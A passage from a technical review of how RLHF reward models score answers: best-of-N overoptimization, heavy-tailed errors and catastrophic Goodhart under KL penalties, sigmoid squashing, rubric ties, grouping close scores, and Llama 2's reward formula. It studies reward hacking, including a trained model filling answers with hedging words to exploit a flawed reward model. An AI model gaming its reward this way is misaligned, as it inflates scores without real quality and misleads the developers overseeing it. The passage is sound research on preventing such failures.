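Gui and colleagues first simulated 162 settings, combining nine kinds of error, six correlations between score and true quality, and three distributions of true quality. Each setting used 20,000 pools of 512 answers. With uniformly distributed quality, neither Gaussian nor Laplace errors caused a clear decline in quality. Student-t errors with six or fewer degrees of freedom caused a clear decline at all six correlations. With Student-t errors with 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512, although the theory predicts an eventual decline.

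A more accurate reward model delayed the decline and made it smaller, but didn't prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the loss of quality after the peak from 0.50 to 0.30, on a scale from −1.73 to 1.73.

In twelve further simulations, the size of the reward model's errors depended on the quality of the answer. When the errors were largest on bad answers, the quality of the selected answers declined in four of six settings. In the worst of these, best-of-N ended up doing worse than random selection. In another of the four, the simulated reward model still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

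In a test with real reward models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500, and four reward models scored the same answers. None showed a statistically clear decline when given both the question and the answer.

One of them, Tulu-3 8B, failed when it received the answer without the question. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower by N = 256 (95 percent interval, 3.2 to 8.8 points). As the theory requires, the highest-scoring 1 percent of answers were less accurate than average, by 3.1 points. When the model also received the question, the highest-scoring 1 percent were 5.4 points more accurate than average.

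Much of the failure may have come from the unusual chat format, and the missing question probably doesn't explain all of it. The answer-only input also put the answer in the user's turn, where the question normally goes. When the researchers kept the usual format and replaced the question with a placeholder, accuracy peaked at N = 96 and then fell by only 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

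The broadest test used PPE, a public dataset with 32 answers per prompt from four language models released in 2024. Gui and colleagues combined 13 reward models with five tasks, covering math, science, general knowledge, instruction following and code. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the four highest-scoring answers to each prompt were at least as accurate on average as the full set of 32. The other six were all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems:

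| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-RM-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

These reward models were close to chance, or worse, at ranking programs in general, so their failures weren't confined to very high scores. The results also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The four programs that Eurus scored highest were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them and 13 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. Incorrect programs near the top of the ranking looked more polished than other incorrect ones, since they were about 13 percent longer and more often had documentation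 and an explanation around the code.

Gui and colleagues then tested whether a developer could find and fix such failures. They split the prompts into two halves, used one half to choose a cap on N where the top four answers were worse than average, and measured accuracy on the other half. Swapping the halves gave 130 tests. The chosen cap clearly helped in nine, eight on code and one on science questions. On the six failing combinations, it raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32. A rule that picks answers at random but favors higher ranks did equally well.

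The accuracy of the top four answers predicted almost perfectly where a cap would help, with a ROC AUC of 0.983 (guessing gets 0.5). Ordinary pair accuracy scored 0.972, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer top-four accuracy. The spread of the top scores alone scored only 0.355. Detecting the problem required correctness labels, which neither raw nor squashed scores can replace.

### Correct and incorrect answers compete for the top score

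For problems with checkable answers, best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses this comparison to explain why accuracy can rise at first and then fall as N grows.

Picking the higher-scoring of two answers beats drawing one if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. The code results fit this rule. Both reward models that ranked more than 50 percent of pairs correctly did best at N = 2, and the four below 50 percent did best at N = 1.

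At large N, the spread of the scores matters more than their average. The highest of n draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). Write c for correct answers and w for wrong ones. If wrong answers have a lower mean but a larger spread, the two maximums meet at about

n\* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

Yano and colleagues measured these quantities for several reward models. One was the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 model based on Qwen3-8B, which scored answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Correct answers had a mean score of 6.4 and a standard deviation of 1.48, while incorrect answers had a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2.74. The means differ by 3.9 and the standard deviations by 1.26, so √(2 ln n) is 3.1 at the crossover and n\* is about 125.

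The same calculation for other 2025 reward models, using answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to the same problems, gives very different crossovers:

| Reward model | Mean score, correct / incorrect | Standard deviation, correct / incorrect | Crossover n\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 11 / 5.7 | 4.7 / 5.3 | above 10¹⁶ |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 6.4 / 2.5 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 125 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-4B | 11 / 7.8 | 1.4 / 2.5 | 55 |
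| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-1.7B | 4.2 / 1.1 | 1.4 / 2.3 | 280 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.42 / −0.86 | 0.6 / 1.1 | 18 |

These crossovers are too unstable to use as forecasts. If the standard deviation of the Qwen3-8B model's scores for incorrect answers were 2.5 instead of 2.74, its crossover would move from 125 to about 1,600. The Gaussian formula also assumes that scores are symmetric around their mean. On GSM8K, all these models' scores for incorrect answers are skewed toward low values, so much of the extra spread is at the bottom, where it can't affect which answer scores highest.

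Results from very large pools suggest that the formula is too pessimistic. Yano and colleagues used 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem and language model pairs. In 71 percent of the cases they examined, incorrect answers had a lower mean score and a larger spread than correct ones. The Gaussian theory predicts eventual collapse in such cases, yet average accuracy kept rising up to N = 8,192 with three Skywork models and the RB2 model. With the Qwen3-8B version, accuracy rose from 33 percent at N = 32 to 39 percent.

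The average obscures failures on some problems. On those that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, accuracy with the same reward model stayed near 16 percent up to N = 512 and then fell to 5 percent by N = 8,192. PPE's pools of 32 answers were too small to show such late declines.

### The same winner from a different distribution

Extreme-value theory describes how the highest value in a sample behaves as the sample grows. After proper rescaling, the maximum can approach only three types of distribution. Gaussian scores lead to the Gumbel type and heavy-tailed scores to the Fréchet type. The Weibull type covers many distributions with a finite upper limit, such as the uniform distribution. Yano and colleagues use all three types to extend their analysis beyond Gaussian scores.

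Applying a sigmoid can change the tail type of a score distribution without changing which answer scores highest. Suppose centered scores follow the standard logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is the sigmoid. The win probabilities are then uniform between 0 and 1. The median highest raw score is 7.3 among 1,000 answers and 14.2 among a million, and the corresponding win probabilities are 0.9993 and 0.9999993. Progress looks large and continuing in raw scores but almost absent in win probabilities, even though both describe the same answers with the same true quality.

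| Raw scores | Type of maximum | Type after a sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Gumbel | Weibull |
| Gaussian | Gumbel | Gumbel, with a finite upper limit |
| Student-t | Fréchet | None of the three |

The sigmoid also caps Gaussian scores at 1, but so few of them come close to 1 that their maximum still has a Gumbel limit. Student-t scores pile up so tightly just below 1 that no linear rescaling of their maximum converges to a non-degenerate distribution as the pool grows. Whether scores are heavy-tailed therefore depends on the scale used to measure them.

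A sigmoid can still affect best-of-N indirectly if the rule for when to stop sampling depends on the shape of the score distribution. One such rule, proposed by Yano and colleagues, fits two Gaussian curves to the scores drawn so far, treats the higher curve as the scores of correct answers, and stops once N passes the estimated crossover. With the RB2 model, it saved 32 percent of the draws planned for N = 8,192 and raised overall accuracy from 34.3 to 35.0 percent.

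Suppose correct answers have a mean centered score of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The estimated crossover is about 3,000 samples when calculated from raw scores but about 4 when calculated from win probabilities, because the sigmoid compresses the correct answers' scores near 1. A developer who applied the sigmoid before estimating the crossover would stop sampling far too early.

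*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) also adapts the search to the upper tail of the scores. For each prompt, it moves between an aggressive rule close to best-of-N and a cautious one that stays nearer to the starting model. Hsu and colleagues report better results than fixed rules on math, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. Their scores run from 0 to 1, and they call the tail "heavy" when many answers score close to the maximum, which is almost the opposite of how Gui and colleagues use the term.

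Squashing the scores with a sigmoid would make this kind of tail look heavier. If centered scores are spread evenly between 0 and 8, 10 percent of answers are in the top tenth of the range. Applying a sigmoid and rescaling the results to 0 to 1 raises that share to 63 percent. The method would then choose more cautiously, even though the reward model was no less accurate. Yano and colleagues raise the more basic problem that a heavy tail in the combined scores does no harm if correct answers produce it.

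### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

In training, the size of an error matters as well as its rank. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, another model can have an arbitrarily high mean score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. In that case, a KL penalty doesn't guarantee quality, however large its weight.

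The proof works by making a few extremely high-scoring answers slightly more common. Suppose the chance of scoring above t is 1/t². Raising the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a million to one in 100 adds at least about 10 points to the mean score, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Raising the probability of a score above one million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 adds just as much, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. If scores follow a standard Gaussian distribution, raising the mean by 10 points requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

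If the extreme scores come from errors, the trained model gives ordinary answers 99.999 percent of the time and badly overrated ones the rest. Its mean score is far higher than the starting model's, but its true quality is no better. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. They acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of quality. They also point out that training might not find models with such tiny divergence, because other models have high rewards too.

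They measured the scores of two reward models to see which case applies in practice. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately Gaussian. So did the scores of a smaller model, based on Pythia 1.4B, for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

Because sampling rarely finds extreme scores, Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would score too highly. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above Llama's average and was extremely unlikely under Llama. Using it 1 percent of the time would raise the mean score by about 0.02 points and add 13 nats of KL divergence from Llama, so this sequence can't produce a high mean reward at a small divergence.

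Starling's scores were light-tailed, but it still had one of the largest accuracy losses in Gui and colleagues' code tests, where its top four programs were 16 points less accurate than average. The two tests used different inputs, but together they show that the shape of the score distribution is weak evidence of a reward model's quality, because a model can score bad programs above good ones without giving any of them an extreme score.

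Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. If the reward is between 0 and 1, a rare answer cannot add much to the mean. Pinsker's inequality implies that raising the mean win probability from 0.5 to 0.9 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.32 nats.

The sigmoid has to apply to each answer's score before averaging, as in PAR. If training applied a sigmoid to the model's mean raw score, a few enormous scores could push the result close to the sigmoid's ceiling while barely increasing divergence from the starting model. Kwa and colleagues conclude that nearly optimal models would then be no better than the starting model.

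Ruling out that extreme case doesn't make the answers near the ceiling good. Take the earlier example, in which half of all answers are correct, and suppose that a sigmoid and a substantial KL penalty make training treat all answers with scores above 4 alike. The table compares the accuracy of those answers with the accuracy approached at ever higher raw scores:

| Errors | Correct, all scores above 4 | Correct, extreme scores |
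|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 98% | 100% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 67% | 50% |
| Gaussian, twice as large on incorrect answers | 6% | 0% |

Ignoring differences between scores above 4 lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points when errors are Gaussian, but prevents a 17-point loss when they are heavy-tailed. When errors are larger on incorrect answers, most answers scoring above 4 are already wrong, and training with either a ceiling or raw scores would push the model toward them.

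## Measurements of reward models at the top of their range

A ceiling can erase information about the best answers only if the raw scores contained it. Measurements since 2022 suggest that, at the top of their range, some reward models barely distinguish excellent answers from good ones, and many give very different scores to equally good answers.

### Accuracy falls as answers improve

The Anthropic comparisons used in several of the training experiments above come from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' choices. To check calibration, they compared the share of pairs the model ranked correctly at each score gap with the sigmoid of that gap. The accuracy of models trained only on helpfulness data closely matched the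 sigmoid, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

A reward model that is well calibrated across all pairs may still be poorly calibrated among the best answers. When Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They suggest that sophisticated answers are harder to compare, that the training data contains few of them, and that two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores. Similar scores alone would lower the accuracy of even a perfectly calibrated model, which ranks 88 percent of pairs correctly when the scores differ by 2 but only 62 percent when they differ by 0.5. The fall in accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that the model is worse calibrated at high scores.

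The same difficulty affects another of their measurements. Their final reward model correctly ranked 74 percent of answer pairs from the initial language model, 70 percent from best-of-N sampling, and 67 percent from models trained with RLHF.

Bai and colleagues split the comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained language models against one reward model and scored their answers with both. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the independent one.

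The reward model predicted larger improvements than crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of the excess arose because the predictions used different conversations from the ones crowdworkers judged. Counting only which answer the reward model preferred, and ignoring the size of its scores, did not significantly change the excess. So inflated high scores were not its main cause in this experiment, and squashing them would probably not have removed it.

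Bai and colleagues proposed collecting new comparisons from the latest trained models, whose answers score higher. They tested this with two 52-billion-parameter training runs that used equal amounts of data. One run trained its reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's answers, and the other used about 15,000 comparisons each from the initial model, best-of-N sampling and RLHF-trained models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the language model from the run with mixed data. This fits the earlier calculation that comparisons between strong answers are far more informative than comparisons with a weak reference.

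The harmlessness data had the opposite problem. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful answer at each turn, and the conversation continued from it, so the data contained few comparisons between sophisticated replies to harmful requests. Some early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. In the LSC experiments, which used the same harmlessness data, training on raw scores encouraged similar behavior.

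### Rubrics that tie excellent answers

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured agreement separately for strong and weak answers. Their reward comes from a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria weighted from 1 to 3. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. Like a win probability, this reward cannot exceed 1, but it can give two answers exactly the same score.

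GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the rubrics and also served as the reference judge. For 1,000 prompts, the researchers drew pairs of strong answers from Qwen3-8B and pairs of weaker answers from its base version, which had less training. They then refined the rubrics by showing GPT-4.1 pairs of answers and asking for criteria that distinguished them. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. The table shows how often the rubric agreed with the judge:

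| Rubric | Strong answers | Weaker answers |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined on one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined on four great pairs from diverse models | 47.9% | 69.8% |

A score of 40.3 percent is hard to compare with chance because the judge had to choose one of the two answers, while the rubric could tie, and a tie counted as an error. Random choice without ties would agree with the judge 50 percent of the time. A rubric that tied on 20 percent of pairs and chose randomly on the rest would score 40 percent. If the rubric tied on 40 percent of pairs, a score of 40.3 percent would mean that it agreed with the judge on 67 percent of the other pairs.

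*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives half credit for ties, which puts random guessing at 50 percent regardless of how many ties there are. Under that rule, the initial rubric would score 50.3 percent with 20 percent ties and 60.3 percent with 40 percent ties. Zhang and colleagues don't report tie rates with their results, so readers can't separate ties from wrong rankings.

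The improvement from 40.3 to 49.2 percent is too large to be sampling noise, since each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, assuming each prompt supplied one pair. The changes on weaker answers are small enough to be mostly noise.

Refining a rubric can break a tie. In one medical example, two answers correctly diagnosed a blood clot behind the eye, and each earned 18 of 20 points. The refined rubric added a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer mentioned such imaging. After this and other changes to the rubric, the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

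Training with the refined rubrics also produced better models. On health questions, a model trained with the initial rubrics beat Qwen3-8B in 21.7 percent of comparisons, against 31.4 percent with rubrics refined on four great pairs and 34.4 percent when the pairs came from diverse models. GPT-4.1 judged these comparisons too, so the gains partly reflect closer agreement with its preferences. But scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by experts, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer runs, models trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and declined, while those trained with rubrics refined on pairs from diverse models kept their gains much longer.

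### What mistakes at the top cost

Zhang and colleagues argue that overoptimization comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring answers. Their proof uses quantile rewards, so that the starting model's rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If Q(u) is the true quantile of an answer whose reward is u, the best model under a KL penalty of weight γ has a win rate against the starting model of

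∫₀¹ Q(u) exp(u/γ) du / (γ(exp(1/γ) − 1))

At γ = 0.05, answers in the top 10 percent receive 86 percent of the weight. Reversing the order of the bottom 10 percent would change the win rate by less than a millionth. This table applies the same model to three ways of scoring the top 10 percent, with all other answers scored correctly:

| Order of the top 10 percent | Win rate at γ = 0.05 | Limit as γ approaches 0 |
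|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.0% | 100% |
| All tied at their average reward | 93.4% | 95% |
| Reversed | 92.3% | 90% |

Giving the best answers equal rewards lowers the win rate by up to 5 percentage points if the reward model would have ranked them correctly, but raises it by up to 5 if the model would have ranked them backward. A reward ceiling near the top has a similar effect. The losses are small because an excellent answer and a good one have almost the same win rate when both beat most of the starting model's answers. Performance could fall much more on a task that needs the single best answer.

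### Strong examples don't always help

Rubrics are a different kind of reward from Bradley-Terry models, so their ties say little about those models. Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry reward models on health questions, with GPT-4.1 supplying the labels:

| Source of the compared answers | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 26.8% | 0.304 |
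| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

The reward model was worse when it was trained on comparisons between Gemini's stronger answers than on comparisons between the trained model's own answers. Using both kinds of comparison raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned superficial features from the added answers, ones that appeal to a language-model judge. The strong answers that helped in the 2022 Anthropic experiment came from the developers' own models, which may explain the different result. The amount of data may also matter, since other developers have successfully trained reward models on millions of answers from outside models.

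Evidence from standard benchmarks is also hard to apply to training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, correlated negatively with the quality of the language model trained with it. Accuracy on the prompts used in training was a better guide.

*RMGAP* (2026) tested reward models on diverse preferences. The best of 24 model configurations picked the best of four answers 49.27 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random picking. Picking the best of four is harder than ranking a pair because the model must score the best answer above three others at once. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the models tested, ranked 69.97 percent of pairs correctly. If errors are independent and Gaussian and the other three answers are equally good, a model with that pairwise accuracy would pick the best answer about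 47 percent of the time. The result therefore shows limited accuracy overall, with no sign of an extra weakness among the best answers.

### Different scores for equally good answers

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward models distinguish too much between responses. For example, the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" has several correct answers because the tournament includes singles and doubles. The Skywork V1 reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap implies odds of about 66 million to 1 that Djokovic is the preferred answer. Jack Sock, who did not win, scored −18.8, slightly above Farah.

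Applying a sigmoid to these scores removes some of the false gaps, depending on the reference:

| Answer | Correct | Raw score | Win probability against Sock | Win probability against Hsieh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | −1.3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | −1.7 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | −8.2 | 1.000 | 0.5 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | −15.4 | 0.968 | 0.001 |
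| Robert Farah | yes | −19.3 | 0.378 | 0.000 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 | 0.5 | 0.000 |

Four of the five correct answers get nearly the same reward when the reference is an incorrect answer, but when the reference is a correct answer, Djokovic's reward is almost 1 and Cabal's is almost 0. A stronger reference therefore magnifies both real and false differences between good answers. Changing the reference can't correct Farah's place in the ranking, because a sigmoid preserves the order of the scores.

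Viswanathan and colleagues measure discriminative ability and specificity separately. Discriminative ability is the probability that a better answer outscores a worse one by more than a tolerance ε. Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers score within ε of each other. If ε is 0 and no two answers get exactly the same score, a reward model can rank every unequal pair correctly and still have a specificity of 0.

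Raising the tolerance improves specificity but lowers discriminative ability. In a simplified model, quality comes in whole steps and the reward model adds a uniform error of at most half a step. The average of the two measures peaks at 5/6, at a tolerance of two thirds of a step. Rounding each score to the nearest step would make both measures perfect. This result depends on quality coming in separate steps. If quality varies continuously, rounding loses real differences.

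### Turning close scores into ties

In practice, developers don't know where the steps are, so *Discretizing Reward Models* estimates them from the reward model's uncertainty. Its method scores each answer four times, randomly switching off 2 percent of the network's units each time, and uses the spread to estimate the uncertainty of that answer's score. It then calculates the probability that two answers' scores differ by less than a set amount Δ, and groups answers together only if this probability is high for every pair in the group. The lowest group gets the smallest whole-number reward and each higher group gets one more, so the method also discards the size of the gaps between groups.

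For the two Skywork reward models, Viswanathan and colleagues set Δ, the score gap treated as a tie, to 10 points. They chose the settings using only 13 handwritten prompts. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 10-point gap means odds of about 22,000 to 1 that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. If treating such gaps as ties improves a reward, its raw scores are a very poor measure of how much better one answer is than another.

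They tested the method on the Ties part of RewardBench 2, whose prompts can have several correct answers. They counted all correct answers to a prompt as equally good and set the tolerance at 10 percent of the spread of scores for that prompt. In each cell, the first figure is for raw scores and the second for grouped scores:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Prompts with every correct answer above every incorrect one |
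|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4% | 42.4 → 52.5% | 99.0 → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0% | 45.2 → 50.4% | 88.2 → 67.7% |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6% | 41.4 → 78.5% | 83.3 → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4% | 35.4 → 56.0% | 68.6 → 36.3% |

All four reward models gave equally correct answers similar scores less than half the time. Grouping raised specificity in every case, but its drawback looks much larger in the last column, where a prompt counts as a failure if even one incorrect answer is grouped with a correct one. The test uses questions with clear right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often reward models give different scores to two excellent essays of equal quality, which judges may disagree about.

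### Whether training exploits false differences

To see whether false differences affect training, Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model with a known flaw. In 80 percent of its training pairs, only the preferred answer followed the instructions correctly. In the remaining 20 percent, the answers were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". A language model trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions, then worse as it filled its answers with hedges. A model trained on grouped scores hedged less and stayed accurate.

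Clipping the most extreme 20 percent of scores worked well when hedging pairs made up 10 percent of the data, but failed badly when they made up 20 percent. A false difference can lie well inside the clipping limit, so clipping isn't a reliable substitute for grouping.

They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on ordinary reward models and tested it on math and instruction following. Across 24 comparisons, grouping won 10 by more than one standard deviation, and they judged the other 14 to be no different. With only three runs per setting, this is a lenient test. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the results were:

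| Reward model | Penalty weight 0.01, raw / grouped | Penalty weight 0.05, raw / grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 / 49.6% | 51.9 / 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 / 47.8% | 51.6 / 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5 / 45.9% | 48.5 / 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 / 38.0% | 20.8 / 45.1% |

The 33.4 percent includes a run that collapsed because the model answered the examples in the prompt instead of the question. Models trained on raw scores sometimes failed in the same way. With GRM, grouping added 6.4 points under the weak penalty, but strengthening the penalty without grouping added 9.0. Under the strong penalty, grouping added only 0.5. As with the sigmoid, optimizing less may give part of the same benefit. ArmoRM is the clearest exception, since the stronger penalty barely helped it and grouping helped under both penalties.

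### Training a reward model on its own false gaps

False differences can also grow if a developer trains a reward model further on its own scores. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asks for the topic of a passage about early color film. Two correct answers with the same meaning, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", scored 7.469 and 7.719.

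One baseline in the experiments samples 16 answers to each prompt, labels the highest-scoring one as better than the lowest-scoring one, and trains the reward model on that pair with the Bradley-Terry loss. The gap of 0.25 between the two scores here corresponds to a predicted win rate of only 56 percent, so the gradient is still 88 percent as large as it would be for a tie. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart. Because the answers don't differ in quality, the reward model can widen the gap only by learning to favor some feature of the wording.

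This problem becomes more common as the language model improves. If the model answers a question correctly 80 percent of the time, about 3 percent of groups of 16 contain only correct answers. At 95 percent accuracy, 44 percent do, and the method creates a false preference for each of those groups.

Their alternative, SAVE, trains the reward model to predict the average score of the language model's answers to each prompt. It sorts the answers into a set above this average and a set below it, leaving out those too close to it, and trains the reward model to separate the two sets. In the example, the predicted average was 5.375, so both correct answers went into the upper set. The loss formula implies that training then pulls their scores slightly closer together, because the term for the upper set is lowest when all its answers score the same. SAVE thus avoids the false preference, but it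 also shrinks real differences between answers above the average.

Across six reward-model benchmarks, SAVE modestly raised the average accuracy of the original 3-billion-parameter reward model, from 76.0 percent to 76.7 or 77.3, depending on which language model supplied the answers. The highest-against-lowest baseline scored 76.0 and 76.1, so widening false gaps did not visibly reduce average accuracy. These benchmarks mostly test whether a better answer scores higher than a worse one, which it can still do while false gaps grow. A 4-billion-parameter language model trained with the improved reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 54.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7 percent when trained with the original.

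### Why both faults can occur together

Noise in a reward model's scores can both hide real differences in quality and create false ones. Suppose each score equals true quality plus an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If one excellent answer is 0.2 points better than another, the model ranks them correctly only 56 percent of the time. Its scores for two equally good answers differ by 1.1 points on average.

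The usual tests can also make one fault look like the other. If two strong answers are equally good and the judge must still choose one, no reward can predict the choice better than chance. If half of the strong pairs in *Chasing the Tail* were true ties that GPT-4.1 settled at random, even a perfect reward could agree with GPT-4.1 on only 75 percent of the strong pairs, and a rubric that correctly scored the tied pairs as equal would get no credit for them. The specificity test treats all correct answers as equally good, so it counts a real difference in clarity or completeness as a false one.

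Benchmark averages can also hide the distinction. *RightDiff* (2026) describes RM-Bench as testing both whether reward models miss subtle differences in content and whether style sways them, but in every RM-Bench pair one answer is better than the other. RewardBench 2 tests ties, but they count for only a sixteenth of its average score.

Treating answers as tied works well when the differences between their scores are mostly noise. It stops training from exploiting small false gaps, but it can't show which of two answers is better or correct a wrong ranking between groups. A sigmoid also compresses differences, but the amount of compression depends on how far an answer scores above the reference, even where the reward model is accurate. Grouping answers by estimated uncertainty targets the noise more directly, if the uncertainty estimates are accurate.

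When a reward model misses real differences between answers, developers need new evidence, such as more detailed criteria or comparisons between strong answers from the model in training. Labelers must be able to mark ties in those comparisons, or the new data will create more false gaps. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers express how strongly they preferred an answer, but left out the weakest preferences and any ties. A developer could instead keep tied pairs and give each answer a label of 0.5. The Bradley-Terry loss for such a pair is lowest when the two scores are equal, so the same data could teach a reward model which differences matter and which don't.

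## What released systems and software do with the score

Meta's published formula for its Llama 2 chat models removes the sigmoid from the reward score to balance the score against a KL penalty. Alibaba's published formula for its Qwen2.5-Math models applies a sigmoid so that the score can be combined with a check of whether the answer was correct. For people who download a reward model, the software's default settings often determine whether they get a raw score or one passed through a sigmoid.

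### Llama 2 removes the sigmoid

Meta trained Llama 2 against two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, but used only one of the two scores for each answer. According to its technical report, *Llama 2* (2023), training used the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe answers, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. If R is the chosen score after a sigmoid, the reward was

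whiten(logit(R)) − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

Meta said it whitened the raw scores to make training more stable and to balance the reward properly with the KL penalty. The logit function, ln(R/(1 − R)), recovers the raw scores by reversing the sigmoid. Whitening usually means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Meta set the KL penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion.

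Whitening the squashed scores directly would have given a different result, as four example answers show:

| Raw score | After the sigmoid | Whitened without the logit | Whitened after the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −1.73 | −1.34 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.43 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.9999 | 0.65 | 1.34 |

Both versions have the same overall spread, but the top two answers are 0.89 apart with the logit and only 0.01 apart without it. The logit adds no information, because the network calculates the raw score before any sigmoid.

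Meta kept the sigmoid scale for its safety threshold of 0.15, which corresponds to a raw score of −1.73. That score has no fixed meaning in the Bradley-Terry model, so Meta checked the threshold against labeled data. On its safety test set, 89 percent of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, and the threshold caught 55 percent of all unsafe answers. The reward can also jump at the threshold, where it switches from the safety model's score to the helpfulness model's. An answer that becomes just safe enough to cross the threshold gains 4.7 points before whitening if its raw helpfulness score is 3, but loses 1.3 points if that score is −3.

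Meta reports that whitening was important but gives no figures to support this. The success of the released models is weak evidence for the formula, because Meta trained them over five rounds and, until late in training, relied only on picking the best of several sampled answers. A sigmoid doesn't change which answer scores highest. Meta also retrained its reward models as new comparisons arrived, and suggests this may explain why it saw no divergence between its reward scores and human preferences.

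Mean-std scaling is similar to whitening, and it didn't prevent overoptimization in Fu and colleagues' experiments, which used the same penalty weight as Meta's two largest models. Meta decided when to stop training by evaluating its models on held-out prompts, which may have mattered more than whitening.

Meta's accuracy figures also give some reason for caution about small differences in raw score. Its helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7 percent of helpfulness pairs when they rated one answer "significantly better", but on only 54.7 percent when they rated it "negligibly better" or were unsure. Removing a sigmoid enlarges differences between high-scoring answers whether or not the model ranked them correctly. But the 54.7 percent figure covers close pairs at every level of quality, so it doesn't measure accuracy among the best answers.

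### Qwen2.5-Math adds one

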